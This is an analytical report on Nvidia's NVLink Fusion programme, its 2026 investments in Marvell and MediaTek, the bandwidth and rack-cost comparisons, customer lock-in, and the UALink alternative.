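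The difference matters when calculating transfer times, because data going from one chip to another use only one direction of each link. Suppose an accelerator sends 90 gigabytes, roughly the size of a model with 90 billion parameters stored at one byte each. NVLink splits the data evenly across 18 links, so each carries 5 gigabytes. At 50 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes a tenth of a second.

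Nvidia states that NVLink has 14 times the bandwidth of PCIe Gen5. That puts a full-width PCIe connection at about 128 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, or 64 in one, so the same 90-gigabyte transfer takes 1.4 seconds over PCIe. The table uses one-way figures throughout and ignores the small share of bandwidth used for addressing and error checks. Comparing NVLink's two-way figure with PCIe's one-way figure would make the gap look like 28 times.

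| Connection | Speed in one direction | Time to send 90 GB |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe Gen5, 16 lanes | 64 GB/s | 1.41 seconds |
| Scale-out network, 800 Gb/s | 100 GB/s | 0.90 seconds |
| NVLink, fifth generation | 900 GB/s | 0.10 seconds |
| NVLink, sixth generation | 1,800 GB/s | 0.05 seconds |

A link that is 14 times faster makes the whole system less than 14 times faster, because the chips also spend time computing and reading their own memory. Nvidia estimates that each doubling of NVLink bandwidth improves a rack's AI performance by 30% to 40%.

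The current, sixth generation of NVLink matters most for the Marvell deal. The announcement does not name a generation, but it lists the Vera CPU, which Nvidia pairs with sixth-generation NVLink. Nvidia rates this generation at 3.6 terabytes per second for each accelerator and 260 terabytes per second for a rack of 72. The first NVLink GPU, in 2016, had 160 gigabytes per second, according to The Next Platform. Nvidia's d-Matrix announcement gives 3 terabytes per second for each accelerator, but this is probably a loose rounding, since 72 accelerators at that rate would total only 216.

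Nvidia also claims that NVLink moves data between accelerators with a third of the delay of systems based on off-the-shelf Ethernet and handles ten times as many packets per second. It does not identify the Ethernet system it used for comparison, so these figures are harder to check than the bandwidth. An NVLink domain is the set of chips that can reach one another through NVLink switches. The largest today has 72 accelerators, and Nvidia plans domains of up to 1,152 in later generations.

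### What compatibility leaves open

Marvell and Nvidia describe NVLink Fusion systems as "fully compatible with NVIDIA systems". That is reasonable for the cables, racks, cooling and network, but customers have to provide much of the software themselves.

An NVLink port does not let another company's accelerator run programs written for CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia promises access to hundreds of CUDA libraries for systems that pair a custom CPU with its GPUs, where the GPUs still do the AI work. It makes no such promise for custom accelerators. Their designers must supply the compiler, which turns a model into instructions for the chip, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic.

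Customers get some help with communication software. Nvidia's NCCL library moves data between GPUs and already works with PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models. In the slides, NCCL has one layer for GPUs and another for custom accelerators, and the accelerator has its own driver underneath. A customer can reuse Nvidia's methods for finding the quickest path through a rack, but someone has to write and maintain the code specific to its chip. Amazon has had a software team working on Trainium for years, but a newer company may find this work harder than attaching the chiplet.

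Memory sharing also depends on the design. A CPU and GPU joined by NVLink-C2C can use all of each other's memory, and the hardware keeps the data consistent. Across the rack, accelerators can read and write one another's memory through NVLink, but XPU.pub attributes this consistency only to NVLink-C2C. If the designers have connected only the DMA engines, programmers must also schedule each copy in advance. One rack could therefore work much like a single large processor, while another with the same NVLink bandwidth works more like a very fast network.

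Published accounts conflict most over whether custom accelerators and Nvidia GPUs can share one NVLink domain. Tom's Hardware reports that the two can communicate over NVLink. Omura, writing for Astera Labs in *Why Connectivity is the New Frontier of AI Infrastructure*, makes the same claim. Counterpoint Research's *Beyond NVLink Fusion* (2026) places Marvell's XPUs on the same high-speed fabric as Nvidia's GPUs.

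Nvidia's own descriptions are narrower. It describes connecting all the XPUs in a rack into one domain, and it plans for d-Matrix's racks to work alongside separate racks of Nvidia GPUs. For Trainium4, it describes Amazon's chips and its own GPUs working together through a common rack design. On its NVLink Fusion product page in August 2026, Nvidia promised that custom XPUs would integrate with GPUs and described them as sharing a data centre, but did not mention a shared domain. By November it had changed the wording to XPU systems integrating with "GPU rack-scale systems".

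A mixed domain may still be possible, since both kinds of chip use the same switches and NCCL has a layer for each. But the systems Nvidia describes in detail keep the two kinds in separate racks, and a buyer should assume that arrangement unless Nvidia confirms otherwise.

Separate racks would still suit what Nvidia calls disaggregated inference, in which one group of chips processes a user's prompt and another generates the answer. The two groups could use different kinds of chip, and they mainly need to exchange data at the handover. Splitting a single layer of a model between GPUs and custom accelerators would be much less practical, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly over links about a ninth as fast as NVLink.

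## The companies' case that buyers of custom chips gain choice

Nvidia and Marvell presented their partnership as a benefit to companies that want their own AI chips without having to build everything around them. In a joint release that Marvell published on 31 March 2026, they promised customers "greater choice and flexibility". Huang said demand for generating AI output was surging and the partnership would help customers "build specialized AI compute". Murphy stressed the growing importance of fast connections and optics.

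On Marvell's earnings call in May, Murphy said hyperscalers would have "complete flexibility to mix and match custom and merchant capabilities", according to Benzinga's *Full Transcript*. Merchant chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, are available to any buyer. His argument depends on the claims that some AI work runs better on specialised chips and that Nvidia's rack saves the designers of those chips time and money.

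### Why a buyer might want a specialised chip

Huang was talking about inference, whose two stages make different demands on a chip. The first stage, prefill, processes the prompt and takes a lot of arithmetic. The second, decode, generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory again, so the arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time. A chip that is efficient at prefill can therefore be inefficient at decode.

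Amazon now uses different chips for the two stages. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, describes a system that runs prefill on Trainium3 and decode on a new chip with fast on-chip memory. Amazon's language model Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. Nvidia also sells more than one kind of inference processor. The joint release lists both its GPUs and its LPU, a low-latency chip that came from the start-up Groq, as products that custom chips could work with. In a live conversation, Huang and Murphy discussed the benefits of dividing work among different machines, according to Marvell's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Joins Matt Murphy to Discuss AI Infrastructure*.

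There is also good evidence that custom chips can be cheaper to run. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, found that Trainium3 and Google's TPUs matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens, including the full cost of ownership. They attribute Trainium3's advantage partly to Amazon's cheap supply chain and partly to the chip's design.

These results support custom chips more than they support NVLink Fusion. Amazon connects up to 144 Trainium3 chips through its own NeuronSwitch, so they do not need Nvidia's rack. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon also plans to sell Trainium3 to outside customers in 2027. Some buyers will therefore be able to get a specialised chip without designing one or joining Nvidia's programme.

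### What Nvidia's rack could save

Nvidia set out the argument for its rack most fully in December 2025, when it announced that Amazon would use NVLink Fusion. A hyperscaler that designs an accelerator also needs a scale-up network, connections to storage and other racks, trays, cooling, power delivery and management software. Nvidia says developing all this can cost billions of dollars and take years. The hyperscaler must then manage dozens of suppliers and hundreds of thousands of components, and one late part can delay the whole project. NVLink Fusion customers can buy from suppliers that already make these parts for Nvidia's racks.

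The time saved could matter as much as the money. An accelerator that arrives a year late has to compete with a newer generation of GPUs, so a late rack can waste the work that went into the chip. Nvidia offers NVLink Fusion with each generation of its racks, which should let a customer focus on its next processor without designing another switch.

Nvidia's estimate is plausible because the company has already built such racks in volume. However, the estimate is not based on a comparison of projects with and without NVLink Fusion. Nvidia also advertises up to three times the performance and revenue from inference with its NVLink switches. That figure comes from comparing a system that connects 72 Nvidia GPUs with one that connects eight, and both use NVLink switches. It is a reason to connect more chips, but not to prefer NVLink to another switch that connects as many.

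The shared rack more clearly benefits a company that uses both GPUs and its own chips. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), said on 1 December 2026 that AWS planned to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). If Trainium racks fit the same space as Nvidia's, AWS could prepare a building before deciding how many of each to install. This practical form of choice would be valuable when demand is hard to predict.

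Nvidia extended the same argument to the chip itself in August, when it added NVHBM memory. NVHBM moves the memory controller out of the accelerator and into the memory stack, which Nvidia says frees up to 25% more area for computing. Several memory makers are to offer the same standard version, so a customer should need less engineering work to use more than one supplier.

### The favourable analysts

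Analysts who welcomed the deal expected customers to gain flexibility and Nvidia to keep its central position. Reuters quoted Jacob Bourne of the research firm EMarketer, who expected investors to see the deal as "reducing friction" because other suppliers' chips could work in data centres dominated by Nvidia. Large technology companies were expected to spend at least $630 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, so custom systems could be a large market even with a small share of that spending.

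In *Will NVIDIA Investment Accelerate Marvell's XPU Growth?*, Futurum analyst Burke (2026) argued that businesses need several types of chip for different workloads and that no single vendor's architecture is enough. He also saw the deal as proof of NVLink's "inevitable momentum" as the main network in AI data centres. That claim was too strong, because AMD, Intel and Broadcom had all stayed out of NVLink Fusion, as TechRadar pointed out at the time in *'The inference inflection has arrived'*. Futurum discloses that it does research and advisory work for many technology companies, though Burke held no shares in the companies he discussed.

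Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research described the programme as a "standardized" route to Nvidia's AI factories. It is standardized in that every accelerator designer can use the same chiplet and rack, although Nvidia alone controls the link. Shah also expected the deal to put strong pressure on AMD and Broadcom, but there was little sign of that pressure in Broadcom's long-term TPU agreement with Google, disclosed six days later.

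Nvidia takes a commercial risk by opening its racks. DIGITIMES reported concerns that NVLink Fusion could dilute demand for Nvidia's own products, since it helps companies that want to compete in custom chips. A customer that fills a rack with 72 of its own accelerators does not buy 72 Nvidia GPUs for it. That risk makes the promise of choice more credible, though critics object that the customer still depends on Nvidia for the link.

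### What Marvell gains over other design houses

Marvell, MediaTek and Alchip had all been in the NVLink Fusion programme since its launch, when Marvell (2025) promised customers "greater flexibility and choice", nearly the same words as in the 2026 release. The wish to give buyers choice therefore explains the programme better than it explains why Nvidia bought $2 billion of Marvell's stock, which mainly changed Marvell's position among the design houses.

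Marvell's most certain gain is the cash, though the company did not urgently need it. In May it forecast about $1 billion in advance payments to suppliers during the fiscal year, half of what Nvidia invested, and its finance chief expected to cover them from the balance sheet and operating cash flow.

The second gain is Nvidia's endorsement, which Burke thought validated Marvell's place in the custom-chip market. A customer that picks a design house depends on it for years, and an NVLink Fusion customer also needs the accelerator and Nvidia's chiplet to work in one package. Nvidia has more reason to help a company it partly owns, and Murphy said in May that the two companies' teams were working closely together. If Marvell got earlier technical information or faster help as a result, rival design houses would find that hard to match, but neither company has promised it.

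Marvell may also hear of more potential orders, because Nvidia deals with most companies large enough to commission an AI chip and can now refer those that want one to Marvell. Burke gave AWS as an example of a customer that Marvell could support through NVLink. Murphy overstated Marvell's role when he said that it "uniquely" provided the bridge between custom and merchant chips. Other design houses also offer NVLink Fusion.

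His case was stronger on the range of Marvell's products. Marvell was developing switches for UALink and for ESUN, a scale-up standard based on Ethernet, and was also working with Nvidia on NVLink Fusion. A customer could therefore stay with Marvell and choose among three kinds of network.

Many of Marvell's 18 existing custom projects are probably not candidates for NVLink Fusion. Murphy said that more than ten of Marvell's custom projects were for "XPU attach" chips, such as network cards and memory expanders, which sit beside an accelerator. Most of these probably have no use for Nvidia's chiplet.

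### Amazon's plan for Trainium4

The strongest evidence of demand for NVLink Fusion came from Amazon in December 2025, almost four months before Nvidia invested in Marvell. Amazon announced that it was designing Trainium4 to support NVLink Fusion to improve the chip's scale-up performance. Trainium4 would work with Amazon's Graviton CPUs and Elastic Fabric Adapter network in MGX racks. Amazon said this would give customers "cost-effective, rack-scale AI infrastructure that supports both GPU and Trainium servers".

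ETCentric's *Amazon Rolls Out New AI Chips, UltraServers and AI Factories* quotes Amazon as saying that, besides the Trainium4 accelerator, it would support NVLink Fusion in Graviton chips and in Nitro, the hardware that handles networking and security for its servers. Nvidia said Trainium4 would use the sixth generation of NVLink and called the project the first in a collaboration spanning several generations.

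When Amazon announced that Trainium4 would include NVLink Fusion, it had just released Trainium3 with its own switch, which doubled the bandwidth inside each system. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* called the inclusion of NVLink Fusion one of the most surprising parts of the announcement. Amazon would be unlikely to plan to use a competitor's switch unless it expected a benefit. Its stated reasons were performance, cost and flexibility, while Nvidia made the claims about faster deployment and lower risk.

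Amazon may also be keeping the option to choose between Nvidia's switches and those of other suppliers. Introl's *Amazon's Trainium3 throws down the gauntlet in the AI chip wars* reported that Trainium4 would support NVLink Fusion "alongside UALink". Amazon's announcement mentions only NVLink Fusion, so the report is plausible but unconfirmed. If the report is right, having that choice would strengthen Amazon's position in negotiations with Nvidia.

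Trainium4 had not reached production by early December 2026, and Garman said he expected the first systems in the second half of 2027. He raised Amazon's target for the chip's performance in four-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that speeds up AI models, from at least six times Trainium3's to ten times. He also raised the planned gain in memory bandwidth from four times to five.

Garman did not mention NVLink in the remarks that Haranas published. But Nvidia had confirmed in August that Amazon's chip division would support NVLink Fusion "starting with Trainium4", so the plan most likely still stood. Neither Amazon nor Nvidia credited Marvell with a role in Trainium4 when they announced it. TechRadar noted in March that the Marvell deal left open whether the two companies would work together on Trainium. Trainium4's success would be evidence for NVLink Fusion, but it would be evidence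 for the Marvell investment only if Marvell helped design the chip.

### Other chips and the forecasts of March

d-Matrix's Raptor is the other named accelerator with a public NVLink Fusion plan. It may be a better test of Nvidia's argument than Trainium4, because d-Matrix, a start-up, has far less money than Amazon to develop its own rack.

Reports differ on which companies use the technology. heise online's *Amazon with new AI accelerator and Nvidia technology in the future* lists Intel and Qualcomm as already using Nvidia's link technology, while TechRadar lists Intel among the companies outside NVLink Fusion. Even when a company has agreed to use the technology, customers may not be able to buy a finished chip.

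There is least evidence for accelerators designed by Marvell. In May, Murphy said that Marvell had won several new custom designs since the previous quarter, but he did not connect them to NVLink Fusion. When an analyst asked whether they were accelerators or attached chips, he declined to give details. He expected the partnership to "create new market opportunities" for both companies, but according to Converge Digest, Marvell's management said its forecasts largely excluded revenue from scale-up switching, including NVLink Fusion.

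The table compares the main claims that the companies and favourable analysts made in the spring with what had happened by early December.

| Claim | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demand for running AI models will keep growing | Borne out. AWS alone planned to add two million Nvidia GPUs in two years. |
| Some workloads suit specialised chips | Borne out, but largely by chips that do not use NVLink, such as Trainium3 and Google's TPUs. |
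| Buyers will put custom accelerators in Nvidia-compatible racks | Partly borne out. Amazon and d-Matrix made plans, but Trainium4 was not yet in production. |
| Nvidia's rack saves customers years of work | Still a forecast. A finished customer project would be the first real test. |
| The partnership will bring Marvell and Nvidia new business | Still a forecast. Murphy named no NVLink Fusion customer when he presented the partnership in May. |

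The lack of a named Marvell customer is only weak evidence against the deal. Murphy said new custom designs typically take about two years to produce revenue, so a customer that chose Marvell because of the March announcement would be unlikely to have chips in volume before spring 2028.

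## The critics' case that Nvidia profits from chips meant to replace its own

An NVLink Fusion rack might save a chip designer years of work, but it contains parts that only Nvidia sells. Critics of the Marvell deal concluded that Nvidia had found a way to earn money from the chips meant to replace its GPUs. Within days of the announcement, Tom's Hardware wrote that NVLink Fusion was starting to look like "a tax on custom ASICs". On 4 April 2026, The Next Web called the investment a toll booth.

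Both articles based their case on the programme's two rules: every system must include at least one Nvidia product, and Nvidia chooses who receives a licence. A hyperscaler that fills such a system with Marvell accelerators still pays Nvidia for other parts, though not for GPUs. Tom's Hardware concluded that Nvidia had stopped fighting custom chips and was bringing them into its own infrastructure.

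### What the rules require

The component rule was stricter at the launch in May 2025, when customers could not replace both the CPU and the GPU. In a technical post that month, Nvidia described custom accelerators working with its CPUs, switches and network cards. The Next Platform could not establish whether customers had to take all of these parts, but presumed they did. xpu.pub's *Nvidia GB300 board connects CPU and GPUs with NVLink* (2025) inferred that the condition was likely looser, and that a licensee needed an Nvidia chip at one end of a link.

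Nvidia's August 2025 slides show that it had relaxed the rule. A year later, it wrote that accelerators could connect to its Vera CPUs "or other ecosystem CPUs". Its NVLink Fusion product page now mentions no minimum number of Nvidia parts.

A written rule hardly matters any more for custom accelerators, because buyers cannot use NVLink without paying for Nvidia's chiplet and switch. The critics were therefore right that Nvidia earns something from every rack that connects custom accelerators through NVLink, though the required purchase is much smaller than the full list of products they quoted.

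The licensing rule has not visibly changed. Nvidia still names its partners one by one and has published no licence that any chip designer can sign. *Alchip responds to report that Nvidia is reportedly keeping prized NVLink tech* (Tom's Hardware, June 2025) relayed a DIGITIMES report that Nvidia also controlled the software that starts and configures the links. A source at Alchip had reportedly warned that customers might struggle to deploy their chips if Nvidia withheld access to some layers of the protocol. Alchip responded that it was enthusiastic about NVLink Fusion but did not address the warning. Nvidia's slides partly support the report, since they list link configuration and routing among the functions of Nvidia's own software. Neither the slides nor the report identifies a customer that Nvidia has refused.

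IBM's experience shows why Nvidia's control of the licence could matter. IBM's Power9 processors had NVLink ports, and the two companies used them to build the Summit and Sierra supercomputers for American national laboratories. IBM left NVLink off its next processor, Power10, although The Next Platform is certain that IBM could have included it. The companies had failed to agree on how to collaborate on the laboratories' next machines, and AMD won those contracts. IBM lost its fast connection to Nvidia's GPUs, but Nvidia also lost the sales, which gives it a reason to use its control carefully.

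### What a rack is worth to Nvidia

A simple comparison shows how much Nvidia keeps when a customer replaces its GPUs. Take a rack with 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs, and suppose that the customer buys everything except the accelerators from Nvidia in both cases. Nvidia's revenue is then:

GPU rack = 72G + 36C + M + S + N

Custom rack = 72L + 36C + M + S + N

G is the price of a GPU, C the price of a CPU, M the price of the memory that Nvidia resells with the CPUs, S the price of the NVLink switches, and N the price of the network cards and DPUs. L is what Nvidia earns from each custom accelerator, mainly for the chiplet. The other terms cancel out, so Nvidia's revenue falls by 72 × (G − L).

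Nvidia doesn't publish its component prices, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports Morgan Stanley's estimates of $55,000 for a GPU and $5,000 for a CPU in the Vera Rubin rack, which uses Vera CPUs. At that price, the rack's 72 GPUs cost $3.96 million. Each $1,000 that Nvidia charges for a chiplet would recover $72,000 of that. There is no public estimate of the chiplet's price, but Nvidia would have to charge as much for it as for a whole GPU to recover the full amount.

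The CPUs are worth more to Nvidia than their price. They cost $180,000 a rack, but in Morgan Stanley's main scenario Nvidia also buys their memory modules and resells them at a 70% gross margin, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell!* (2026). If cloud companies bought the modules directly, the price of a rack would fall from $7.8 million to about $6.7 million. If they paid the same for memory as Nvidia does, that saving implies that Nvidia charges roughly $1.6 million a rack for it. Nvidia could lose both the CPU and memory sales if a customer used its own CPUs.

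Morgan Stanley's published figures don't list the switches and network chips separately, but they set an upper limit on their combined cost. Subtracting the GPUs, CPUs and about $2 million of memory from the rack's price leaves about $1.7 million. According to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, this remainder includes cooling, power supplies and circuit boards as well as Nvidia's chips. The boards, liquid cooling and assembler's share come to about $340,000, which leaves at most $1.3 million for Nvidia's switches and network parts.

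| Part | Rack of Nvidia GPUs | Custom accelerators, all other parts from Nvidia | Custom accelerators, CPUs and network cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 accelerators | $3.96 million | 72 × L (price not public) | 72 × L (price not public) |
| 36 CPUs | $0.18 million | $0.18 million | None |
| Memory for the CPUs | About $1.6 million, if Nvidia resells it | About $1.6 million, if Nvidia resells it | None |
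| NVLink switches | Price not public | Same as in the GPU rack | Same as in the GPU rack |
| Network cards and DPUs | Price not public | Same as in the GPU rack | None |

Amazon plans to use its own CPUs and network hardware with Trainium4, so its racks would be closest to the last column. On these estimates, each would bring Nvidia less than $1.3 million plus chiplet revenue, compared with as much as $7 million from a rack of GPUs.

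Amazon may buy more than that. According to the headline of StorageReview's *AWS and NVIDIA to Deploy 2 Million More GPUs in 2027-2028*, Vera CPUs are coming to Trainium, but the article describes them only as another option for Amazon's cloud customers. Amazon is also working with Nvidia's NVHBM memory, which would raise L if Nvidia charges for the design.

Whether Nvidia gains overall depends on what each customer would have bought without NVLink Fusion. Suppose a custom rack brings Nvidia a fifth as much revenue as a GPU rack, and customers who would not have bought GPU racks would have built their own networks and paid Nvidia nothing. The programme then adds to Nvidia's revenue only if fewer than one in five custom racks replaces a GPU rack. The critics count Nvidia's revenue from custom racks but do not make this comparison. The effect on profit is harder to judge because Nvidia's margins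 on chiplets and switches are not public.

Custom CPUs carry much less risk for Nvidia. Rolf Bulk, an equity analyst quoted in RTTNews' *Nvidia Unveils NVLink Fusion To Integrate Third Party CPUs*, warned that NVLink Fusion could reduce demand for Nvidia's CPUs, but expected the added flexibility to make its GPUs more competitive. At Morgan Stanley's prices, a customer that replaces 36 Nvidia CPUs still spends $3.96 million on Nvidia GPUs.

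### Where the argument goes too far

The Next Web wrote that the deal ensures "every custom chip Marvell designs" for hyperscalers brings Nvidia revenue. Only chips that customers put in NVLink Fusion systems can do that, and no published term of the deal requires Marvell's customers to use those systems rather than continue ordering chips for their own racks.

Marvell's July agreement to supply chips for Google's TPU systems is a good counterexample, because nothing public suggests that Google will pay Nvidia for those systems. Marvell could even take some sales from Nvidia, since a custom Marvell network card would replace one of Nvidia's in an NVLink Fusion rack.

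Nvidia's stake gives it an ordinary shareholder's small claim on the profit from every chip Marvell sells, but customers pay nothing extra for it.

The Next Web also predicted that NVLink Fusion would become the default connection for custom AI chips, largely because Nvidia's CUDA software makes it the easiest choice. This argument is reasonable for custom CPUs, which work beside GPUs that run CUDA, but much weaker for custom accelerators, which still cannot run CUDA programs.

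### How a customer could become locked in

Critics made a better case when they turned from revenue to how hard it is for customers to leave Nvidia's platform. In September 2026, Patrizio argued in *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek to extend its grip on AI* that NVLink Fusion helps lock customers in because it will not connect to AMD's processors. IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia–MediaTek Deepen AI Platform Collaboration* describes Nvidia as trying to make its proprietary network a mandatory gateway for custom accelerators.

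The lock-in would build up over time. Before the first design, a hyperscaler can compare NVLink with other networks and choose another at little cost. Once its engineers have packaged the accelerator with Nvidia's chiplet, written software for Nvidia's switches and filled data centers with Nvidia-style racks, changing networks means redoing much of that work. The hyperscaler can keep the accelerator's standard UCIe interface, which makes a later change cheaper, but it still needs another chiplet, package and switch.

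Nvidia also sets the pace of upgrades. Under its August 2025 roadmap, new systems arrive on a "one-year rhythm", chiplet bandwidth rises from 1.8 to 3.6 and then 5.4 terabytes per second, and a new rack called Kyber follows the present design. A customer that wants the faster network has to fit a newer chiplet, perhaps before it had planned to redesign its accelerator. Nvidia (2026) presents this as a benefit, promising that customers' chips can "evolve alongside future NVIDIA architectures".

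The pricing power this gives Nvidia depends on whether buyers have a good alternative, such as the open UALink standard. If they do, Nvidia could not charge much more than the price of a comparable network plus the cost of switching to it.

### The companies' reply

Nvidia has always been open about wanting to stay at the centre of these systems. At the launch, Dion Harris said the programme would give customers more choice and create opportunities for innovation "with Nvidia at the center", according to GIXtools' *Nvidia opens NVLink to competitive processors*. Peddie (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek* that when Nvidia was asked in 2026 whether helping custom chips would hurt its GPU sales, it answered that it thought of itself as "an infrastructure provider, not a chip builder". Peddie sees a real change in how the company describes its business. The description is exaggerated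 for a company that earns about $4 million from the GPUs in one rack, but it explains why Nvidia would accept a smaller sale.

Nvidia's best answer to its critics is that a partial sale is better than none and that buyers are free to refuse. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were developing accelerators anyway, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek* pointed out in September, and Nvidia could not necessarily stop them. It could only try to sell them the network, CPUs and racks to go with those chips.

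Amazon's decision supports this answer, because Amazon already had its own working switch when it chose NVLink for Trainium4. It is buying a service in place of something it could have built, so "tax" is a poor word for the payment. CC Lee, a hardware manager at Amazon's chip division, said NVLink Fusion offered a proven rack design and access to multiple suppliers. Nvidia published his remarks in its promotional material, so they are weaker evidence than Amazon's plan to use the product.

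Another endorsement in the same material, from Vince Hu, who runs MediaTek's data-centre business, supports the critics' case. Hu said that customers could deploy a rack with Nvidia GPUs and develop their own accelerator at a different pace. This means a customer wouldn't be left with an empty building if its chip were late. It also means Nvidia would sell a full set of GPUs first, and its rack, and probably its switches, would stay in use when the custom chip arrived.

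### How far the programme has spread

Nvidia began NVLink Fusion with eight partners in May 2025 and listed 16 by the time it announced d-Matrix's plans in 2026. On 8 November it added the South Korean chipmaker Rebellions and SK Telecom, which plans to install Rebellions' R200 accelerators in its AI data centre.

| Partner's role | Original partners, May 2025 | Later partners |
|---|---|---|
| Designing custom chips for customers | Alchip, Marvell, MediaTek | GUC |
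| Building or deploying their own accelerators | None | Amazon (December 2025), d-Matrix (2026), Rebellions and SK Telecom (November 2026) |
| CPUs | Fujitsu, Qualcomm | Arm (November 2025), SiFive (January 2026), Intel |
| Manufacturing | None | Samsung (October 2025) |
| Design tools and circuit blocks | Cadence, Synopsys | None |
| Connections between chips | Astera Labs | Ayar Labs, Lightmatter |

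The later partners fill gaps in the supply chain. Samsung offers to design and manufacture compatible chips on its two most advanced processes, which gives customers a large foundry besides TSMC. Arm lets the many companies that license its CPU designs add NVLink, and SiFive does the same for RISC-V, an open alternative to Arm's instruction set. Intel, which had stayed out at the launch, is a notable gain for Nvidia. Qualcomm, an original partner, is missing from the 2026 list, and Nvidia does not explain why.

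The number of NVLink Fusion partners overstates how many rivals pay Nvidia. The CPU makers among them mostly help Nvidia sell GPUs. Fujitsu, for example, is working with the Japanese research institute RIKEN on a supercomputer that will use Nvidia's GPUs, according to mashdigi. Only Amazon, d-Matrix and Rebellions have named accelerators that will use NVLink. The partners cover most of the trades needed to build a custom rack, but Amazon is the only one of the four largest cloud buyers to have joined. Google, Meta and Microsoft are not partners, nor are Broadcom and AMD.

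### The MediaTek investment

On 31 August 2026, five months after the Marvell deal, Nvidia announced that it had bought $3.5 billion of convertible bonds from MediaTek, out of a $3.9 billion issue in which Google's parent company, Alphabet, also took part. A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors, also competes with Marvell in designing custom AI chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek as part of expanded AI chip partnership* (2026).

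The deal expanded what MediaTek, an NVLink Fusion partner from the start, would offer. MediaTek will combine a customer's accelerator design with Nvidia's NVLink chiplet, a direct link to Nvidia's CPUs and NVHBM memory, then handle the packaging and manufacturing. Nvidia's technology would therefore make up more of the custom chip, and Nvidia could earn more from each accelerator even when the customer chose other companies' CPUs and network cards.

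Patrizio says MediaTek adopted NVLink Fusion in return for Nvidia's investment. The joint announcement does not make either conditional on the other, and it does not commit MediaTek to using NVLink for all its custom chips. MediaTek also works on Google's TPUs, which do not use NVLink, and Alphabet's purchase of the bonds suggests that Google did not expect the deal to end that work.

Nvidia invested in both Marvell and MediaTek, which were already its partners. The published terms leave the design houses' customers free to choose another network. A hyperscaler that wants NVLink can now have two Nvidia-backed design houses compete for its business, and Nvidia sells the chiplets and switches whichever one wins the contract.

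## Whether buyers have an alternative to NVLink

By early December 2026, buyers had an alternative to NVLink, though it was newer, less proven and different from the one UALink's founders had planned. Critics of the Marvell deal usually named UALink as the alternative, but no company appears to have put a native UALink switch into a production rack by then, and Marvell had just cancelled its own. However, AMD was producing a 72-GPU rack that sends UALink traffic through Ethernet switches, and Broadcom was selling Ethernet chips for the same job.

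### How UALink works

Like NVLink, UALink is "memory-semantic", meaning it lets one chip use another's memory directly. This is faster than an ordinary network, where software has to pack the data into a message and unpack it at the other end.

UALink has four layers, as APNIC's *Scale up fabrics* (2025) explains. When an accelerator needs a value from another chip's memory, the protocol layer makes a standard read request. The transaction layer packs requests into 64-byte units called flits. The data link layer groups the flits into 640-byte blocks and adds a check, so that the receiver can ask for a damaged block again. The physical layer then sends the bits, using electrical signalling borrowed from Ethernet. A switch forwards each request by reading a ten-bit number that identifies the destination. Ten bits allow 1,024 different numbers, so one UALink network can join at most 1,024 accelerators.

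The UALink Consortium ratified version 1.0 on 8 April 2025, at 200 gigabits per second per lane, according to insideHPC's *UALink Consortium Releases Ultra Accelerator Link 200G 1.0 Spec* (2025). A lane is the smallest unit of a link, and designers choose how many to give each accelerator. A UALink accelerator would need 36 lanes to match the 900 gigabytes per second that a fifth-generation NVLink accelerator can send, and 72 to match the sixth generation. Converge Digest's *UALink 1.0 Released for Low-Latency Scale-Up AI Accelerators* reports that 93% of this bandwidth is usable. In principle, UALink can therefore be as fast as NVLink if a chip has room for enough lanes and somebody makes a suitable switch.

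UALink 2.0 followed on 7 April 2026, a week after the Marvell deal. It added arithmetic in the switches, which NVLink already offered, as well as central management and support for chiplets, according to Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance* (2026). Network World's *New v2 UALink specification aims to catch up to NVLink* (2026) reports that the consortium also moved the rules for the two lower layers into a separate document, so that it can adopt faster lanes without rewriting the rest. Kurtis Bowman, the consortium's chair, told The Register that 400-gigabit networks would soon be available.

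UALink's chiplet specification matters most for lock-in because it complies with UCIe, the open standard that also connects a custom accelerator to Nvidia's NVLink chiplet. A customer leaving NVLink could keep the same accelerator design and attach a UALink chiplet instead, if a supplier sold one.

The UALink specifications are also free for anyone to download, StorageNewsletter notes, while Nvidia chooses its NVLink licensees one by one. The UALink consortium had 100 member companies at the end of 2025, according to the research firm ABI Research. But when it published version 2.0 of the specifications, it was still planning its programmes for testing whether different suppliers' products work together. A buyer who combined one company's UALink accelerator with another's switch would have had to do that testing itself.

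According to The Register's article, the consortium hopes that "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, will want one network for any GPU they install. But Matt Kimball, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, pointed out in Network World's *With new Marvell deal, Nvidia is chasing the AI control layer* (2026) that UALink does not support Nvidia's chips, which most of these companies already use. They would have to run at least two kinds of scale-up network.

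### What had shipped by December 2026

UALink hardware was late. In June 2025, Converge Digest's *Marvell Debuts Custom UALink Interconnect for Rack Scale AI Systems* forecast the first products for late 2025 or early 2026. No hardware based on version 1.0 had reached the market when version 2.0 appeared in April 2026, according to *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects*. 3DTested's *UALink roadmap plots course to optimized AI data center interconnects* reports that Synopsys, which sells ready-made circuit designs, said it had delivered UALink designs to makers of both accelerators and switches.

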